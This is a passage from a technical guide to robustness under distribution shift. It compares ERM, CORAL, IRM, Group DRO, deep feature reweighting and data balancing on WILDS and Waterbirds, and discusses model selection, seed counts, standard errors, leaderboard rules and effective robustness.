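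| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Apart from CivilComments, the only gain over ERM is CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam. This gain is only slightly larger than ERM's standard deviation of 1.3 over three runs, and CORAL also lowered macro F1 at familiar cameras from 47.0 to 43.5. On Camelyon17, results vary so much between runs that only CORAL's deficit is clearly too large to be explained by chance.

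The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the three algorithms. The team generally tuned the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, then reused them for the other algorithms and searched separately only for the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM. Batches were also small. With the default of eight examples per domain, an iWildCam batch of 16 covers two cameras, and CORAL has to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features from eight photographs per camera. Larger batches might help CORAL but would not remove the problem in the meadow example.

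Group DRO was designed for subpopulation shift, so there is less reason to expect it to work on new domains. The training camera with the highest loss may be the one with the most blurred pictures or wrong labels, and concentrating on it may not help at a new location. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a model with the lowest possible worst-domain loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain losses. Minimising the worst loss is therefore much like ERM with different weights, and the resulting model may still favour a spurious feature that predicts well in every training domain.

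Later work has not improved the case for IRM. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRM and methods built on its penalty often fail to outperform well-tuned ERM, but it cites the 2020 DomainBed comparison as its evidence.

### Why IRM collapses on iWildCam

IRM scored less than half as much as ERM on both new and familiar iWildCam cameras. Its macro F1 on familiar cameras was 22.4, against 47.0 for ERM, so it failed to learn the task in the first place.

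The WILDS team suspects the way the code estimates the penalty. The penalty is the square of an average gradient, and squaring a noisy average overestimates it. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients from two independent random batches of the same domain, which gives the right value on average. But if the two batches come from a small domain and cannot share examples, they are not independent. For a domain with $n$ examples, whose gradients have mean $\bar g$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected product is

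$$\bar g^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

If a camera has only two photographs, with gradients +1 and −1, the true penalty is 0 but the estimate is always −1. Training can then lower the objective by making the gradients differ more, which does not help the model recognise animals.

Half the iWildCam cameras have fewer than 194 photographs, and the sampler picks every camera equally often, so cameras with few photographs have a large influence. For a camera with 194 photographs, the bias is only $\sigma^2/193$, but the team tried penalty weights of up to 1,000, which could make even a bias that small matter. They did not test this explanation by changing the estimator.

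Small domains probably don't fully explain these failures. IRM's performance also collapsed on RxRx1, from 29.9% to 8.2%, even though each training batch of that experiment contains over a thousand images.

Having too few training domains may also contribute to IRM's poor performance. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that, in a linear setting, the practical version of IRM is guaranteed to find the invariant classifier only if there are more training domains than spurious features. With fewer training domains, it can fail badly on new ones. This may matter for Camelyon17, which has three training hospitals, but it does not explain why IRM did so poorly on iWildCam cameras seen in training.

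### CivilComments: mostly a matter of label balance

The WILDS team's other runs suggest that Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments does not come from the identity annotations. In these runs, the team balanced or weighted the training data either by label alone (toxic or not) or by label and whether a comment mentions Black people.

| Method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
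|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Balanced sampling | label | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | label | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Balanced sampling | label and Black | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | label and Black | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | label and Black | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO | label and Black | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Showing the model equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments accounts for 13.2 of the 14 points. The remaining 0.8 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The gains from CORAL and IRM also come from balancing, because their code samples equally from the four groups. The same sampling without any penalty does equally well.

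These runs used only one of the eight identity annotations, the one for Black people, because non-toxic comments mentioning them had the lowest accuracy of any non-toxic group. Using it slightly improved accuracy on the groups of comments that mention Black people, but accuracy fell in some other groups, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. An algorithm that handled all eight overlapping identities might improve accuracy more.

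### Waterbirds as a cleaner test

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to contain a strong, known spurious feature, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
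|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Two later papers discussed below mistakenly swap the bird classes.) In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. The score is the lowest accuracy over the four groups.

In Waterbirds, the background alone classifies 95% of the training images correctly, but a model that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it would misclassify every bird on the unusual background. The correlation in CivilComments is much weaker. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 16.4% of training comments that mention any of the eight identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest, so someone who knew only whether a comment mentioned an identity would do best to guess "non-toxic"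 every time.

Waterbirds is the better test of whether a method overcomes a spurious feature. CivilComments has the advantage of consisting of real comments, but a method can do well on it mainly by correcting for the shortage of toxic ones.

Waterbirds also shows that Group DRO needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely a network fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM under several settings:

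| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Much stronger penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Stronger penalty and group-size adjustment | | 90.5% |

With standard training, ERM and Group DRO both classify every training image correctly. All the group losses are close to zero, so Group DRO has no worse group to emphasise. When the network cannot fit every image, ERM fits the larger groups at the expense of the small ones, while Group DRO gives the small ones more weight. The group-size adjustment adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. The 56 waterbirds on land therefore get a larger addition than the bigger groups, to account for the network being more likely to have memorised them.

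### Refitting only the head

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the researcher trains a network with ERM, freezes its featuriser and replaces the head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fit the new head as follows:

1. Take validation examples with known groups, keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
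2. Run them through the frozen featuriser and fit a logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
3. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. It is chosen by splitting the validation data in half, and the model is then refit on all of that data. On CivilComments, where the groups overlap, each comment counts towards the smallest group that contains it.

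| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

DFR matches Group DRO without group labels for the training set, and refitting a head takes minutes. But DFR trains on validation data that Group DRO uses only for tuning. This gives DFR an advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set has no correlation between bird and background. A validation set drawn at random from the available data would have few examples of the rare groups.

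The CivilComments result is weaker evidence about the role of identity, because a group-balanced set also has a far higher proportion of toxic comments than the original data. Balancing labels alone had already given 69.2% with a smaller language model. Refitting the head on data balanced only by label would show how much of DFR's gain comes from balancing the identities.

### Does ERM already learn the right features?

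Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ERM learns the relevant features well enough and that the problem is how the head weights them. Their most direct evidence is a test on Waterbirds images with the background replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the ordinary training set had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, compared with 95.5% on the grey ones for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even when bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the training set, accuracy on grey backgrounds was 94%.

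They also made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, but the digit was easier to learn. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a refitted head predicted the vehicle from the features almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit matched in all of them, the refitted head was much less accurate. The claim can therefore fail when the spurious feature is both perfectly predictive in training and much simpler than the real one.

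*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6% with their original heads. With refitted heads, ERM scored 91.1% and Group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, no group-robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting, so Group DRO evidently helps mainly by producing a better head.

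But the useful features may come from pretraining more than from ERM on the target dataset. Izmailov and colleagues refitted heads on featurisers before and after training them on Waterbirds:

| Featuriser | Never trained on Waterbirds | Trained on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large, larger ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |

ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds as classes, so the larger network had already learnt to recognise them. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether a training method learns the right features, though it can show whether a head uses them. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive.

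Training on the target data matters more for satellite images, which look less like ImageNet photographs. On FMoW, every network improved after training on the dataset. A ConvNeXt Small with a refitted head reached 50.6% in the worst region, above the best leaderboard score at the time (47.6%). But the head was trained on validation images, which are more recent than the training images, so some of the gain comes from adapting to later years. The result also isn't comparable with scores from methods that use those images only for tuning.

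Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data DFR can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The pathology models discussed earlier are obvious candidates for the same problem, since their features often encode the hospital strongly.

### How far simple balancing goes

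Idrissi and colleagues compared data balancing with more complicated methods, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each. They balanced the data either by reweighting, which samples small classes or groups more often, or by subsampling, which discards data until all classes or groups are the same size. For CivilComments, their identity annotation records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, so the scores are not directly comparable with official WILDS results.

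| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CivilComments (coarse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting classes | no | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| Subsampling classes | no | 82.4% | 51.2% |
| Reweighting groups | yes | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 89.1% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 69.9% |

The best Waterbirds result comes from group subsampling, which keeps 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795 images. A network could hardly learn to recognise birds from so few images, so this is further evidence that pretraining supplies most of the features.

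The ERM baseline is also strikingly strong. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' standard setting, 74.9% in the DFR paper and 85.5% in this study, always with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. For the 85.5% result, the team chose ERM's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. A new method's 15-point gain over a weak baseline may disappear when the baseline is well tuned.

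Group balancing beat class balancing by about 4.5 points on the coarse version of CivilComments, so identity information may help more than the WILDS runs suggest. The gain does not require Group DRO, which scored slightly lower than either form of group balancing.

Fixed weights often do so well because, as Sagawa and colleagues prove, some fixed weighting of the data gives the same model as Group DRO when the loss is convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses, however, and the paper gives a non-convex counterexample in which every fixed weighting does worse than Group DRO. The right weights are also unknown in advance, so equal weights are only a guess.

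That guess fails on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Group DRO scored 78.0%, more than eight points above the best balancing method. Group DRO is still worth trying when group labels are available and balancing leaves a large gap.

### Methods that need fewer group labels

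Group labels are expensive, and often nobody knows which groups matter. Just Train Twice (JTT) is designed to find the difficult examples automatically. It trains a first network briefly, on the assumption that this network will mostly use the spurious feature. The examples it gets wrong should then be those where that feature predicts the wrong label. A second network trains on the full dataset with these examples repeated. Idrissi and colleagues searched over repetition counts between 4 and 100.

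In the table above, JTT is no better than tuned ERM on Waterbirds and no better than class reweighting on CivilComments, and it takes about twice as long to train as either. The first network's mistakes can include wrongly labelled examples, which the second network is then trained on many times. This would be a concern on iWildCam.

Kirichenko and colleagues also describe an extension of DFR by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that needs no group-balanced data. It holds out a random part of the training set and refits the head on that part, giving more weight to examples on which the original network has a high loss.

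Wei and colleagues' contrastive method also avoids domain labels. It pulls together the features of images with the same class label, whichever domain they come from. Matching within classes avoids CORAL's problem in the meadow example because it doesn't penalise differences in the mix of species. The method beat earlier ones on five standard domain-generalisation benchmarks, even without domain labels.

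Most methods that avoid group labels in training still need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A small validation set with group labels may be more useful than group labels for the whole training set.

### Acting on a known feature

If a specialist can name the spurious feature, changing it directly may work much better than a general penalty. Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentations randomise features believed to be spurious and keep those that vary between domains but are still useful. Their best version gained 6.3 points on iWildCam, while CORAL gained 1.8. It also scored far above all three algorithms in the WILDS table on Camelyon17, though the training setups differed.

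CORAL is designed to remove every difference between domains, including useful ones such as habitat. Targeted augmentation avoids this, but it needs a way to change the spurious feature without changing the label. This is easy with stain colour and harder with text. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a comment may turn a sensible sentence into nonsense, or change whether it is an insult. On FMoW, nobody has established which regional cues mislead the models, so it is unclear what augmentation should randomise.

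Metadata can help there instead. FINO, described earlier, used subregion and year to raise worst-region accuracy by about five points, whereas CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all scored slightly below ERM on the same dataset. This suggests that domain labels can be useful when the researcher decides which differences to keep.

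## Selecting a model and reporting the result

A training method produces many candidate models, one for each combination of learning rate, penalty weight and stopping point that a researcher tries. Idrissi and colleagues showed that the rule for choosing between these models can change the score more than the choice of method does.

### The official procedure

Every WILDS dataset has a validation set for these choices. For domain generalisation it is an OOD set, from domains that appear in neither the training nor the test data. The WILDS team selected its own models in four steps:

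1. Train a model with each combination of settings, and compute the official metric on the OOD validation set after every pass through the training data.
2. Keep the best pass for each combination (early stopping), then choose the combination with the best score.
3. Train with that combination under several random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the examples.
4. Score the resulting models on the test set, and report the mean and standard deviation.

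On iWildCam, the team tried all nine combinations of three learning rates and three strengths of regularisation. Each ran for 12 passes through the data, and counting the model after each pass gives 108 candidates. The best validation score among so many is partly due to luck. If nine equally good models have validation scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An unbiased estimate therefore needs a test set that played no part in the choice, and the team asks developers to use the test set only for the final evaluation.

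The WILDS example scripts can score every split, including the test set, after each training epoch. Turning this off during development with the `--evaluate_all_splits` option saves time and hides the test scores until the end.

When the best value in a hyperparameter search is at the edge of the range tried, the search should continue beyond it. On Camelyon17 and FMoW, the team's search chose the smallest penalty weights it had tried for CORAL and IRM. Smaller weights would have brought both methods closer to ordinary training (ERM).

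### ID or OOD validation data

The alternative is to select models on ID validation data, meaning held-out examples from the training domains. The WILDS team tried both methods for ERM on six datasets. The table gives OOD test scores in the official metrics, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | Selected on ID data | Selected on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
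| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

(The FMoW and PovertyMap scores in the last column differ slightly from the team's main results, 32.3 and 0.45.)

OOD validation data helped on three datasets and made no difference on the other three. The largest gain, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two sets of runs are independent. The gains on iWildCam and FMoW are also less than twice their standard errors. OOD validation is a sensible default because all three differences favour it, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the Camelyon17 gain suggests.

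Selecting on OOD data also gives ERM a little information about domains it was not trained on. A comparison is fair only if every method has the same validation set, which was not the case for AutoFT on iWildCam.

### Why DomainBed found the reverse

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their benchmark, DomainBed, combines seven image datasets, including PACS and Colored MNIST, with shared code for training and tuning. Each domain takes a turn as the test domain, and models train on the others. They compared three ways to select a model:

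- Training-domain validation holds out part of every training domain, so it is a form of ID validation.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracies on the held-out domains. The winning settings are then used to train a model on all the training domains.
- Test-domain validation uses labelled examples from the test domain. It serves as a reference, since a developer would not normally have these labels.

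Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation led to better test accuracy than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. They also found that, when every algorithm had the same tuning budget, none beat ERM by more than about a point on average.

Differences in procedure probably explain much of the disagreement about validation data. PACS has four domains, so holding one out for testing leaves three for training, and cross-validation trains each candidate on only two of them. The best settings for two domains may not be the best for three. WILDS keeps its validation domains out of training altogether, so researchers test the same model that scored best on the validation data.

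The domains also differ in how closely they resemble each other. Accuracy on photographs may be a poor guide to accuracy on sketches, whereas the validation and test cameras in iWildCam were drawn at random from one pool. This second explanation fits Camelyon17 badly, because its test hospital looks unlike the others, yet OOD validation appeared to help most there, though that benefit may be partly chance.

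It makes sense to use an OOD validation set where the dataset provides one. If it doesn't, and there are only three or four domains, ID validation is reasonable, since holding out a domain would remove a large share of the variety in the training data.

The finding about ERM holds for some algorithms but not all. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results on four DomainBed datasets with training-domain validation and three seeds. With a ResNet-50, CORAL averages 58.1%, below ERM's 59.8%, but a more recent method, SAGM, reaches 61.9%.

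### Camelyon17: when selection fails

The WILDS team trained ten ERM models on Camelyon17, changing only the random seed. The models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points at the validation hospital and 6.4 points at the test hospital. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but the team could not reliably identify those runs using the training and validation data.

Choosing between algorithms is just as hard:

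| Algorithm | ID validation | OOD validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |

The methods rank in the opposite order at the validation and test hospitals. A developer who chose CORAL for its validation accuracy would lose almost 11 points of test accuracy compared with ERM. The OOD validation scores are within 1.3 points of each other, about what chance would produce, so they give no real basis for a ranking. The differences at the test hospital are much larger.

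A likely reason is that models can use stain colour in ways that work at the first four hospitals but fail at the fifth. If so, a model that depends on stain colour can be as accurate at the validation hospital as one that recognises the shape of tumour cells.

With this much variation, reporting only the best run would be misleading. If the test accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of ten ERM runs will average about 80%, ten points above the mean, without any change in the method. The WILDS team therefore asks for ten seeds on Camelyon17 and three on other datasets. In the installation guide, the team also warns against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone. Pretrained weights can make the results much more stable, as the SwAV experiments showed.

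### How many seeds are enough

The standard deviation $s$ describes how much single runs vary. The uncertainty of their mean over $n$ seeds is the standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$. For ERM on Camelyon17, with $s = 6.4$:

| Seeds | Standard error | 95% interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 points | ± 15.9 points |
| 10 | 2.0 points | ± 4.6 points |
| 40 | 1.0 points | ± 2.0 points |

The interval for three seeds is so wide because three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. These intervals use Student's t-distribution, which widens them to account for that.

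A comparison has to include the uncertainty of both methods:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

If both methods vary as much as ERM and each has ten seeds, the standard error of the gain is 2.9 points, and a gain must be about six points to be significant at the 5% level. For a gain of three points to be twice its standard error, each method would need 37 seeds. At the two hours per run that WILDS reports for one V100 GPU, this takes 74 hours per method. Many groups have enough compute for this, but 37 runs is far more than the usual three.

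Results on most other datasets vary less. ERM's standard deviation is 1.3 on iWildCam and 0.1 on Py150, so three seeds can be enough to detect a moderate gain. The WILDS tables give standard deviations, while other papers may give standard errors or confidence intervals. With three seeds, the standard error is 58% of the standard deviation, so reporting it instead can make a result look more precise.

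PovertyMap is a special case because its five results come from different divisions of the countries. Their standard deviation of 0.07 therefore reflects differences between countries as well as random variation in training. Methods should be compared division by division, since a gain of 0.02 in all five is much stronger evidence of an improvement than the two averages and their standard deviations would suggest.

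### Errors that more seeds do not remove

A finite test set adds sampling error. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $m$ independent examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The ERM model for CivilComments correctly classified 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions. The test set has 520 of these comments, so the sampling error is about 2.2 points. Running more seeds hardly reduces it, because every run is scored on the same 520 comments and similar models tend to misclassify the same ones.

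Two methods tested on the same comments can still be compared more precisely than this figure suggests. Suppose a new method corrects $b$ of the old method's errors and makes $c$ new ones. Its gain is $(b-c)/m$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}$$

If $b = 40$ and $c = 20$, the gain is 3.8 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 3.0 points, and the gain would look like noise. The calculation needs both models' predictions on each comment, which is a good reason to publish the prediction files that leaderboard entrants already have to submit.

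Both formulas assume independent examples, and many WILDS examples are not independent. With 85,054 test patches, the first formula gives a sampling error of under 0.2 points for Camelyon17, but the patches come from ten slides, and patches from one slide share a patient and a stain. A better way to estimate the error is to draw ten whole slides at random with replacement, recompute the accuracy, and repeat many times. The spread of the accuracies estimates the error, although ten slides are too few for a precise estimate. On iWildCam, the same method resamples the 48 test cameras.

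### The leaderboard rules

The main WILDS leaderboard ranks training algorithms. Entrants use the default network for each dataset and no external data, so a better score should come from the algorithm. A separate leaderboard accepts other architectures and additional pretraining data. Camelyon17 also has the two tracks described earlier, one of which bars pretraining and stain methods.

The report must also state which unlabelled data was used, if any. The WILDS package gives separate names to unlabelled examples from the training, validation, test and other domains. For Camelyon17, `test_unlabeled` contains patches from the test hospital, so the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with these patches does not measure performance on a hospital the model has never seen.

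The *Submissions* guidelines for MillionTrees, a tree-detection benchmark that follows the WILDS format, are more detailed. Standard entries may use validation data only to choose settings, and may not add it to the training set afterwards. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) would be non-standard under such a rule, because it fits its head on validation examples.

MillionTrees also bars standard entries from using batch statistics at test time. Batch-normalisation layers normally use statistics fixed after training, and recalculating them on test batches partly adapts the model to the new domain. On Camelyon17, every test batch comes from the same hospital, so recalculation could correct for some of that hospital's stain. This can be useful in a real hospital, but it requires a batch of that hospital's slides, and the score should be labelled as relying on one.

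The WILDS software has changed little in recent years. In spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, listed the last code change as January 2024. The WILDS guide still listed version 2.0.0 in September 2026, although the WILDS website described the benchmark as under active development in July. These dates don't show how many people still submit to the leaderboard. Researchers still use the datasets, and the FINO and SAE-FT papers both reported new WILDS scores in 2026. A search for the best current result should therefore cover recent papers as well as the leaderboard.

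### Reporting a departure from the protocol

Many useful experiments break the leaderboard rules. The CLIP experiments described earlier used iWildCam images of 224 or 336 pixels instead of the default 448, and Kumar and colleagues chose their own regions for FMoW. Both choices are acceptable, but scores from such experiments should not be ranked with official ones.

Nguyen and colleagues report such differences clearly. Their method, MESSI, adds several small expert networks to a pretrained transformer and aligns features only between domains that rely on the same expert. Their main results table names the backbone of every model, and its caption gives the selection rule and the number of seeds. They describe their iWildCam protocol separately from the DomainBed one and present the iWildCam experiment as supporting evidence. They use a DeiT transformer, which is not the WILDS default, so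 their iWildCam scores are not directly comparable with scores from the default network.

Their controls also make it possible to see where a gain comes from. On PACS:

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 83.8% | |
| ERM, small DeiT | 86.2% | 2.4 |
| ERM, small DeiT with experts | 89.1% | 2.9 |
| MESSI | 90.9% | 1.8 |

MESSI beats the usual ResNet-50 baseline by 7.1 points, but only 1.8 of them come from its training objective, and the rest come from the network. The objective also slows training, with each step taking about 12 times as long as for the baseline.

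Using the same backbone for the baseline does not always make it stronger. On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, ERM scored 42.0% with the DeiT and 47.2% with the ResNet-50. MESSI's 49.3% is a gain of 7.3 points over the first but only 2.1 over the second. A paper should report both comparisons, because comparing against the same backbone isolates the method's contribution, while comparing against the best available baseline shows whether the method is worth using.

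### A checklist for a reported gain

1. Compare the method with ERM that has the same network, starting weights, input size and augmentation. If the paper has no such baseline, the gain may come from any of these.
2. Check that both methods had the same validation data and a similar number of tuning trials. Be wary if the baseline's best setting was at the edge of the range.
3. Find out which data determined the stopping point. If it was the test set, the score is too high by an unknown amount.
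4. Divide the gain by its standard error, using all the seeds. A ratio below two is weak evidence, and with only three seeds even a ratio of two is not enough.
5. Count the independent units in the test set, such as slides, cameras or comments in the worst group. Thousands of images from a few sources may support only a rough estimate.
6. Look for extra information: external or unlabelled data, labels from the test domains, training on validation examples, or adaptation at test time.
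7. Read the ID score and the scores for individual groups beside the headline figure. A higher minimum can hide losses elsewhere.
8. Look for the same gain on a second dataset, especially if the first was Camelyon17.

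## Comparing accuracy in and out of distribution

A method that raises a model's OOD score may have made the model more robust to the shift, or just better at the task in general. Better networks and longer training, for example, often improve both ID and OOD scores. To tell which happened, a researcher has to know what OOD score is normal for a model with a given ID score.

### Accuracy on the line

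The normal OOD score is often surprisingly predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line after a change of scale. Either of two functions works:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{probit}(p) = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

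Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both functions stretch the ends of the accuracy scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes much larger than a rise from 50% to 51%.

The fits below use the probit scale. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the rescaled OOD scores that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
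| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | | no precise line |

The FMoW result is striking because its OOD score measures accuracy in the worst region in later years. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the FMoW line without shifting it. The fit is much looser for iWildCam models trained from scratch, leaving almost half the variation unexplained. The iWildCam trend also weakened when Miller and colleagues split the training and ID test data differently.

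On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not eliminate this scatter. ImageNet pretraining did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies. Strong augmentation reduced the scatter a lot but did not remove it.

One possible cause of the scatter on Camelyon17 is that patches from the same slide resemble each other. To test whether such similarity increases scatter, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 sets from altered copies of a small number of images. Reducing the variety of the test set increased the scatter far more than reducing the variety of the training set. The Camelyon17 test set comes from ten slides, so it may also have too little variety.

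### How a line can arise

Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple model with two classes. Each input has $d$ numbers, centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centre by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 has an ID accuracy of $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. Writing out the OOD accuracy in the same way gives

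$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and all classifiers fall on one line. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% OOD accuracy.

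The last term vanishes only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learnt. A change of background affects models more if they rely on the background, so $\theta^\top\Delta$ differs between models and can be large. Pretraining data that contain information about the shift can also raise a model above the line.

How well the line fits also depends on the covariance of the noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but 0.44 when it was equally strong in every direction.

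### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues formalised the idea of robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicts. Let $\beta(p)$ now be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $p$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

Suppose the baseline models follow the invented line

$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = 0.9\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}) - 0.8$$

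For a model with 80% ID accuracy, the logit is 1.386, and the line gives an expected OOD logit of $0.9 \times 1.386 - 0.8 = 0.448$, or an accuracy of 61%. If the model scores 66% OOD, it has five points of effective robustness.

| ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.3% | 20.7 |
| 80% | 61.0% | 19.0 |
| 90% | 76.5% | 13.5 |
| 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% ID accuracy along this line more than halves its ID–OOD gap without gaining any effective robustness, so the usual gap is a poor way to compare models of different quality. Effective robustness also accounts for a test set that is harder than the ID data, because the extra difficulty lowers the baseline models' scores too and is therefore already reflected in the line.

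A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. If half of the answers from the model with 80% ID and 61% OOD accuracy were replaced with random guesses, in a task with so many classes that guesses are almost never right, its accuracies would fall to 40% and 30.5%. The line predicts only 23.8% OOD accuracy at 40% ID accuracy, so the model would gain 6.7 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out this loophole and recommend plotting a new method against the baseline models and reporting both accuracies.

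### Which baseline for a pretrained model?

On FMoW, networks pretrained on ImageNet scored higher than networks trained from scratch, both in and out of distribution, but stayed on the same line, so pretraining gave no effective robustness. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning also affected the relation between the two scores. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet photographs helps a network handle new viewpoints, which is useful for images from a new camera but not for satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

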